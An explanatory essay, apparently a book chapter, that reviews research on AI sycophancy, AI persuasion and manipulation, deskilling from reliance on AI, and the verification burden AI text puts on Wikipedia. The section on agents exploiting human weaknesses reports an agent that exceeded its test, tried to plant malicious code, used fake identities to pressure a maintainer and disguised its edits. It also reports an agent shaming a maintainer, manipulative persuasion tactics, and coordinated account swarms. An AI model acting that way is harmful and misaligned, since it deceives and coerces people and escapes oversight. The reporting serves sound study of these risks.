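An AI system can strengthen a person's bias without having any information about that person. If a developer trains the system on the judgements of a group that shares a bias, the system learns the bias and reproduces it in its output. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) describes experiments on this loop with 1,401 people. The AI systems amplified biases in the human judgements they had learned from, and people who then worked with those systems became more biased. The increase was larger than when people interacted with other people, and participants often didn't realise how much the system had influenced them.

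Awareness may not protect people here either. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which decision-makers adopted a biased AI's errors even when they knew its advice could be wrong.

Sycophancy and the feedback loop that Glickman and Sharot studied need different remedies. Sycophancy strengthens each user's existing opinion, so two users with opposite opinions would move further apart. The loop pushes all users in the same direction, so a developer could remove all sycophancy and still pass on a bias that the whole group shares.

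### How much should agreement count for?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to measure the harm sycophancy does. Suppose a user is 60% confident that the flood destroyed the bridge and consults an adviser who is right 80% of the time. In 100 such cases, the user would be right in 60. An honest adviser would agree in 48 of those 60, and would mistakenly agree in 8 of the 40 where the user was wrong. The user would therefore be right in 48 of the 56 cases where the adviser agreed, so hearing the adviser agree should raise the user's confidence to about 86%.

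Now suppose the adviser agrees automatically half the time and answers honestly otherwise. It would agree in 54 of the 60 cases where the user was right (30 automatically and 24 honestly) and in 24 of the 40 where the user was wrong (20 automatically and 4 honestly). So the user would be right in 54 of the 78 cases where the adviser agreed, or about 69%. The adviser disagrees only when answering honestly, so the automatic agreement doesn't make its disagreement less reliable.

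| What the adviser does | Justified confidence if the adviser is always honest | Justified confidence if half the answers are automatic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 86% | 69% |
| Disagrees | 27% | 27% |

A user who doesn't allow for the automatic answers ends up 86% confident when only 69% is justified, an error of 17 points. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), an unreviewed article on the psychology of chatbots, calls such unearned certainty "artificial confidence". The error doesn't cancel out over many users. Of 100 users, 78 would hear agreement and rise to 86%, and 22 would hear disagreement and fall to 27%. Their average confidence would be about 73%, though only 60 of them are right.

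The gap also changes as more advisers agree. If three such advisers agreed, and their honest answers were independent, a trusting user would become 99% confident when only 84% confidence was justified. Asking one agent the same question three times provides even weaker evidence, because its answers are not independent. But when a habitually agreeable agent objects, the user should take the objection as seriously as one from an honest agent.

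### Confirming examples

The adviser in that example gives verdicts, but agents more often give evidence, which can mislead even when every item is true. Batista and Griffiths model a user who forms a hypothesis and asks a chatbot for more data. An impartial chatbot would give examples that are representative of the world, while a sycophantic one gives examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were correct. The user doesn't know this and treats them as fresh evidence.

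The proof shows that the average probability users assign to each hypothesis doesn't change, because the chatbot's examples contain only the users' own guesses. But each user grows more certain, because they keep seeing examples that fit their guess. Suppose the first evidence gives the right hypothesis a probability of 30%. After a long series of such conversations, about 30% of users would be nearly certain of the truth and 70% nearly certain of something false. This can happen even if users reason well and have no desire to be right.

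Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on people with a classic psychology puzzle, in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and must work out the rule behind them. Many guess "numbers going up by two", and a further example such as 8-10-12 seems to confirm it, but in this study the rule was only that all three numbers are even. Each of the 557 participants saw three sequences, and after each one they stated a guess and how confident they were. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, a newer model than those Cheng and colleagues tested, and its instructions varied between groups.

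| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot given no instruction on how to choose examples had about the same effect as one told to choose confirming examples. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone does not seem to have been the obstacle.

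Confirming and contradicting examples differed less clearly than the theory would suggest. The difference in how many people found the rule was not statistically significant, and both groups did far worse than people who saw random numbers. A likely reason is that one contradiction rules out only one guess. The sequence 2-8-14 refutes "going up by two" but still fits "going up by equal steps", whereas a random trio of even numbers can refute several guesses at once. If that's right, an agent that argues against the user's stated view corrects errors less well than one that samples widely. Most people who saw random numbers also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell by more than half the scale on average, so they were far less likely to act on a wrong answer.

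The puzzle took most people about five minutes, and nothing was at stake. People hold firmer opinions about politics or medicine, which could make them harder to sway in either direction.

### Does it help to know that a chatbot is sycophantic?

In the adviser example, a user who knew that half the answers were automatic could correct for this exactly. Real users have to estimate the rate from the conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users doing this. "Delusional spiraling" refers to cases such as that of an accountant who, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

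The simulated user begins undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round, they state a view, usually the claim they find more likely. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks the fact that best supports the view the user just stated, or makes one up if neither supports it. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false claim.

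Few users did so with an impartial chatbot. Half did with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, because its replies contained no information except the user's own first guess. Even 10% sycophancy significantly raised the number of users who did. In this first version, users assumed that the chatbot was impartial.

Forbidding the chatbot to make things up reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to report. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports the false view 40% of the time. When a user states that view, a sycophantic chatbot choosing between two facts can support it whenever at least one of them does, which happens 64% of the time. A user who reads those facts as a fair sample will drift towards the false view, even though every fact is true. An agent that cites real pages for every sentence could mislead users in the same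 way.

Chandra and colleagues then let the user know everything about how a sycophantic chatbot works except how often it is sycophantic. False certainty became much rarer at every setting. It was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when the chatbot was sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time. At higher rates it declined, because constant agreement makes sycophancy easy to detect. When the chatbot was also limited to true facts, informed users did worse than with one that invented facts, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

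The effect on informed users is real but small. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts undecided and reasons with a correct model of the source can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about one time in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they thought possible beforehand. So within the model, users who understand the source are well protected, and the remaining risk matters mainly because so many people use chatbots.

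Real people differ from the simulated ideal reasoner, which Chandra and colleagues regard as the most robust user one could hope for. They note that the accountant came to suspect flattery but carried on regardless. In other studies they cite, some people who noticed sycophancy grew sceptical, while others decided they didn't mind it. But the simulated user is worse off in one respect, because the chatbot is its only source of evidence, whereas a real person with doubts about the bridge can ask a neighbour.

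### When conversation weakens a belief

Talking to an AI can also weaken firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds. Participants' belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) reported that such dialogues also reduce conspiracy belief when people think they are talking to a human.

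Both these debunking dialogues and sycophantic ones can persuade with facts, since one-sided facts strengthened people's beliefs in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. They differ in how the system uses what the person reveals. A sycophantic system uses a person's stated reasons to work out what will please them, while the debunking system answered those reasons because the researchers had told it to. The researchers also chose the conversation partner, but outside an experiment people choose their own. Rathje and colleagues found that most people would pick the one that agrees with them, so a debunking chatbot that works in a study may reach few of the people who need it.

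*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann, is the most direct challenge to the worry about sycophancy. They gave 1,500 participants AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The model was measurably sycophantic, flattering people and offering more considerations in favour of what they were already inclined to do. Yet on average the advice moved their choices away from their initial leanings, which the vast majority of experts in an accompanying survey had failed to predict.

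One possible explanation is that people already know the arguments for their own side. If an agent lists four reasons in favour of the user's view and two against, the user may already know the four but not the two, and so move towards the middle despite the slant. This would also fit the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared sycophantic advice with franker advice but not with no advice. Sycophantic advice could correct people less than franker advice does and still leave them better informed than no advice would.

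A slanted answer can correct someone only if it includes evidence against their view that they didn't already know. The reader who asked about the bridge would get no such evidence, because both pages the agent found tell the same story. Rathje and colleagues' chatbots, which presented one side, made people's views more extreme, and a chatbot that confirmed each guess about a number puzzle kept people from finding the rule. When an agent condenses fifty pages into five sentences, its ability to correct the reader therefore depends largely on whether the summary includes the page that contradicts them.

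## Can agents exploit these weaknesses on purpose?

The agent in the bridge example misread a page, and nobody meant to mislead anyone. But someone trying to deceive the volunteer could have exploited the same trust in a clean record just as effectively.

An agent can come to exploit these weaknesses in three ways. A person or company may direct it to. Its developer may train it to win users' approval or keep them using it longer, and unintentionally produce a system that exploits their biases. Or the agent may be pursuing another task, such as getting code accepted, and influence people who could block it.

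An agent can persuade people without exploiting their weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons to weigh. Most experiments measure how far opinions move, which doesn't show whether manipulation or rational persuasion moved them.

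### AI against champion debaters

The evidence is strongest for agents acting on someone's instructions, because an experimenter can tell a model to persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

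In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy proposals, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

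| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and been paid for about eight hours of research. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

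The AI's lead came from its speed and length. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

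### More claims, less accuracy

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a model persuasive by having 19 models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument to suit the listener's values, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. This is evidence against the fear that an agent will persuade people mainly by studying their individual weaknesses.

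But the models' claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to fabricate information made more of them but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The researchers found some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims.

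Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds, which is too fast to look them up.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular listener, or people may take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, so it's unclear whether facts persuade people better than biases do. If the third is right, an agent that recites facts is also exploiting a mental shortcut, which would work even if the claims were false.

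### Appeals to fear and guilt

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and most of them discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with one group. With another, they gave it only the aim and told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

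In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions called for one, and 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the two groups' opinions and actions on policy did not differ significantly. The manipulative instructions did lead more people to strengthen their existing views about investments, and more people to reverse their views about supplements.

In the corrected version of the analysis, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while maligning other people and sowing doubt about the listener's surroundings correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory. If the model used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, guilt would look less effective than it is.

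The 8.8% figure matters for anyone who directs an agent in good faith. A charity that tells its agent to persuade donors but not to lie may still get some appeals to guilt it didn't ask for.

### Training that nobody meant to mislead

Sycophancy is one bias that training on people's ratings can exploit without anyone planning it. For persuasion, the nearest evidence in these experiments comes from two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see how OpenAI's training had changed between the two, so they couldn't tell whether rewards for approval or engagement contributed to these differences. Both versions were also following instructions to persuade.

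In a controlled test from the same study, researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the highest-scoring of at least twelve drafts at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The scoring gave no credit for accuracy, but the researchers hadn't asked for less accurate replies either. A score based on how long people stay in a conversation would also leave out accuracy, although this study didn't test one.

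### Fake identities on a software project

In July 2026, an agent put pressure on a real person as a step in a technical task. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, a combination the public doesn't get. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

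In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. The programmer Simon Willison points out that one identity pretended to have reviewed the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

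AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone, but it also hadn't told the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but in others it had the instructions it needed and still broke the rules.

Whether the agent did this "on purpose" depends on what the phrase means. In the weakest sense, it means that the agent chose an action because it would help reach a goal. The fake reviewer fits, because it is useful only if a human's approval matters and that human gives weight to what other people think. The agent's change of tactics after the challenge fits too. This sense doesn't require malice, since a chess program also sacrifices a bishop on purpose in this way.

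A stronger sense of "on purpose" requires the agent to have understood that it was deceiving a real person. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

People also use the phrase to assign blame. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to talk of agents "going rogue" because it hides the human decisions behind the incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers have repeatedly taken useful routes that their operators hadn't authorised. Both can be right, since AISI made the incident possible but didn't choose the maintainer as a target. For the maintainer, the weakest sense is enough, because the pressure would have been the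 same whatever the agent understood.

A similar case occurred outside a test, but it is less certain who was responsible. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib, rejected code from an account called MJ Rathbun, which then published a post accusing him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh describes MJ Rathbun as an autonomous agent of unknown ownership that tried to shame him into accepting its code, in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* also presents the agent as autonomous. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* calls it an "alleged AI agent" instead, noting that people had posed as agents on another site. If a person told the agent to write the post, the case belongs with directed agents.

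Researchers at Google DeepMind also expect compromised agents to mislead the people who supervise them, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*.

### Many accounts, one operator

The fake reviewer was an attempt to simulate agreement with a handful of accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) considers what thousands of accounts could do. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little oversight and can work across platforms.

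People have good reason to find agreement persuasive when it comes from independent sources. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a bridge has collapsed, and then five strangers on a local forum say it has. If each stranger is twice as likely to say so when it's true as when it's false, and they formed their views separately, the odds double five times, from even to 32 to 1, and the reader should be about 97% confident. But if one operator wrote all five comments and would have written them whether or not the bridge had collapsed, they aren't evidence of a collapse, and the reader should stay at 50%.

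Older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting the same text at the same times. Agents can write in different styles and post at irregular hours. They can also like each other's posts and spread a claim through communities that rarely agree, so that it seems to have support on all sides. Some real users then repeat the claim, and their comments look independent although they aren't.

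Schroeder and colleagues say their claims about harm are conditional. They forecast that one operator could run thousands of personas, that swarms could test millions of small variations in wording, and that a loss of trust in courts and electoral commissions could make emergency rule easier to accept. The cases they document are more modest. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US, but this shows only that campaigners use AI, not that agents coordinated. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites, apparently for AI systems to read.

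Schroeder and colleagues think the Russian operation was held back by the cost and slowness of human labour, and that AI would remove these limits. But the operation's posts mostly reached a small group of users, and cheaper posts wouldn't necessarily reach people outside that group.

AISI saw agents cooperate without being told to. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. But they were sharing resources for a technical task, not trying to fake public support.

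### Fading effects and refusals

The persuasion experiments may overstate how much agents can change opinion outside a study. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. In the 2025 study, a larger share of GPT-4o's effect remained (36% to 42%), but after only a month.

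The participants were also paid, and few people will argue about policy with a stranger for fifteen minutes for free. But political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations, and none of these experiments measured the effect of an agent that returns every week.

When an agent needs only one decision, it matters less that the effect fades. The donors had already given their money by the time it wore off. A maintainer who is talked into approving malicious code may change their mind the next morning, after other people have installed it.

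Many people resisted. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, so about half remained unconvinced even by the most persuasive partner in the study. The open-source maintainer also refused. Maintainers who review strangers' code have reason to expect trouble, unlike the testers who approved dangerous commands from their own coding agent.

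But refusal has to work every time. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If a reviewer catches 95% of malicious changes and an agent submits twenty, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. This assumes that each attempt is equally likely to succeed, but a reviewer who has caught one fake identity will probably look harder at the next newcomer. That extra scrutiny may also drive away honest volunteers.

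## Does reliance on AI weaken the ability to check it later?

A maintainer can reject malicious code only if they can recognise it. Programmers have usually learned to do this by writing code and looking for their own mistakes, work they now hand to agents. Telling people to pay closer attention won't help if they have lost the ability to check or never gained it.

Discussions of deskilling often merge three effects. Suppose the volunteer in the bridge case accepts the sentence without opening the county history. They may know how to compare a claim with its source but not bother. They may be new to the work and never have learned how, having asked an agent to summarise every source so far. Or they may have checked hundreds of references before agents arrived and since grown rusty. The same false sentence enters the encyclopaedia in each case, but a volunteer who didn't bother can still check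 the next sentence properly if something makes them suspicious, while one who never learned or has grown rusty may look and miss the error.

Saving effort can still lead to missing skills, because people learn partly by doing the work they now skip.

### Less effort while the AI is present

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar et al., 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of their AI use at work. According to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), people with more confidence in the AI tended to think less critically about its output, while people with more confidence in their own skills thought more critically. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort, and it can't show that trust in the AI caused them to think less critically, since an easy task could make someone both trust the AI and think less. Nobody had to work without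 AI afterwards, so the survey doesn't show whether anyone had become less able.

A 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity during essay writing. Weaker connectivity between brain regions may show that someone is doing less mental work at that moment, but it doesn't show that they will write or reason worse next month. Writing a set essay in a laboratory is also an unfamiliar task for most adults, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) lists the study among those with small samples.

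Liu and colleagues gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, but it was removed without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had always worked alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, which removed weak solvers who worked alone but kept those who got their answers from the AI. A second experiment, with 585 people, based exclusions on a test taken beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

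The people who worked alone had just practised on eleven similar problems, which probably helped them on the final ones. Those with the AI may also have become less willing to try. They wouldn't have forgotten how to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour, but in the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for those who worked alone. The difference in the second experiment wasn't statistically significant. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. The results suggest that reduced effort can continue for at least a few minutes after people lose access to the AI, but they don't show a lasting loss of skill.

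### Skills that beginners never acquire

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence about learning, from an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost reports that the trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes.

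The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but when students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The tutoring version raised practice grades by 127%, and its safeguards largely prevented the later harm, but its users still did only about as well on the exam as the textbook group. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

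Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested skills closer to those a code reviewer needs. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. About half an hour later, everyone took a quiz without AI. Engineers who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coders' score, though Anthropic, which ran the study, describes it as 17% lower. Engineers with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

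The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining bugs. People who coded by hand had made more mistakes as they worked, and Anthropic suggests that fixing those mistakes taught them how to debug. If so, an assistant that keeps beginners from making mistakes also takes away the practice they need to catch the mistakes it makes.

Scores among the AI users varied widely with how they used it.

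| What participants used the AI for | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, then answering questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Writing code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Answering conceptual questions only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Writing all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| A few questions at first, then writing all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Finding and fixing faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |

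The two top performers worked almost exactly like the four who had the AI write everything, except that they then asked it questions to check their understanding. But two people are too few to support a recommendation. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who kept asking it to fix faults may have been struggling from the start.

Shen and Tamkin's engineers had an assistant in a sidebar. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edits code directly. In their study, 54 computer science students built a browser game with either the agent or a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot group,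 but they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the better code they started with.

A skilled programmer may be able to review code in general and still not know what a particular program does, because they never had to work it out. This is a narrower loss than failing to learn a library. Students with more background knowledge did understand their code better, however.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes the most direct test of later checking. After beginners had built their programs, researchers planted a fault by removing an instruction to wait for a reply and the code that undoes a failed change. The programs still seemed to work under ideal conditions. Beginners who had used AI without restrictions concentrated on the buttons and other visible parts, while the fault was in the code that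 fetched the data. They could confirm that a button was there but didn't understand what happened after someone pressed it.

All these tests took place soon after people had used the AI, and evidence over longer periods is less direct. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and searched their practice records for a pattern associated with AI use. Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true of users linked to the teams for two elite competitions. Among people who entered in the AI era and reached one of those competitions, those who shifted further towards the pattern tended to perform better without AI. Ambitious users may have used AI to practise more, and others to practise less. But the records are observational, and people who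 were improving slowly for other reasons may have turned to AI.

Nobody has measured the effect across a whole profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them applying skills they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper states that it does not claim current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

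### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on experts losing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who had begun using such software found fewer adenomas when they worked without it.

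*Augmentation or erosion?* compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before AI software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after. All were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers were surprised that the fall was bigger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. But unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average anyway, so this is weak evidence that the AI was responsible. The paper adds that the mix of patients or the season may have changed between the two periods.

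Even if the software caused the fall, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They were still using AI in other procedures, and may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. Such a change might disappear once the doctors had worked without AI for a while.

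A later Norwegian trial is consistent with that. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
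|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors did better while they had the software but neither better nor worse afterwards. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

The trial weakens the case for lasting deskilling but doesn't refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues removed the AI before testing for an effect, while Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using it. The software also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors when it was on. If they had largely ignored it, they would have had little reason to lose skill. With so few doctors, the trial could also have missed a modest effect. The margin of error for the experienced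 group allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. Of the six experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps after the AI period and three found more.

### Calculators and tutors

People also feared that calculators and search engines would weaken the mind. One reply to the worry about AI is that society adjusted by no longer expecting everyone to do long division by hand. That reply fits Liu and colleagues' fraction problems well, because an adult who gets slightly worse at fractions loses little when reliable software can do them.

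The comparison with calculators and search engines is weaker for debugging. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and its user still decides what to calculate, just as a search engine's user still judges the pages. An agent can take over those decisions too, and it makes mistakes that its user may need to find. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging. A drop in persistence, if it lasts, would also matter more than weaker arithmetic, because a person needs persistence whenever the machine fails.

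A second reply is that AI can help people learn if they use it well. Bastani and colleagues' tutoring version supports this. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* also supports it, with an experiment on 274 people in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, against 1.85% with no help. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own, though the study included only six doctors.

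People don't always choose these better ways of working. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Balepur and colleagues' students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Teachers can set tasks that require checking, such as giving students AI-written code with deliberate bugs. Students who tried this in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) reported practising reading, tracing and repairing plausible programs, but their reports don't show that they got better at it.

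The third reply is that losing a skill does little harm if the machine is reliable and someone else can check it. The Norwegian figures suggest that a less experienced doctor who always works with polyp-detection software may give patients better care than one who works without it. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they would have had no benefit to offset any loss of skill.

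The Codeforces results give some hope that a group of people will keep the skills needed to check AI's work, and that contests without AI can identify them. The quality of finished work may no longer show who has these skills. With Balepur and colleagues' agent, students with little background knowledge submitted code as accurate as that of stronger students, but understood it less. An employer who chose reviewers by the quality of their submitted code could therefore pick people who would miss the agent's mistakes.

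## What does AI-written text do to encyclopaedias?

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and the change usually appears immediately, so the encyclopaedia's accuracy depends on volunteers who have the time and skill to find mistakes afterwards.

The basic tool of Wikipedia's editors is the citation. A reader who opens the source for a claim should find the claim in it, a requirement that Wikipedia calls verifiability. Volunteers known as patrollers look over each new article. Others watch recent changes to existing articles, and because the site keeps every earlier version, they can undo a bad edit in seconds. Bots, which are programs that make repetitive edits such as fixing common misspellings, need approval before they start. One of them, ClueBot NG, looks for vandalism. Its developers estimated many years ago that it catches 55% of vandalism, according to Gizmodo's *The bots that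 run Wikipedia*.

People and programs can most easily spot bad text when it looks bad, like an obscenity in a politician's biography. A fluent paragraph with full references used to suggest that its writer had read the sources, so a patroller short of time could reasonably skip it. A chatbot can now write that paragraph in seconds. Suppose a new article has twenty cited sentences, and it takes five minutes to open each source and find the passage. A full check takes 100 minutes, so someone who generates ten such articles in an evening creates almost 17 hours of work for other people. Volunteers never checked every reference in human-written articles either, but people's writing speed used to limit how much unchecked text could build up.

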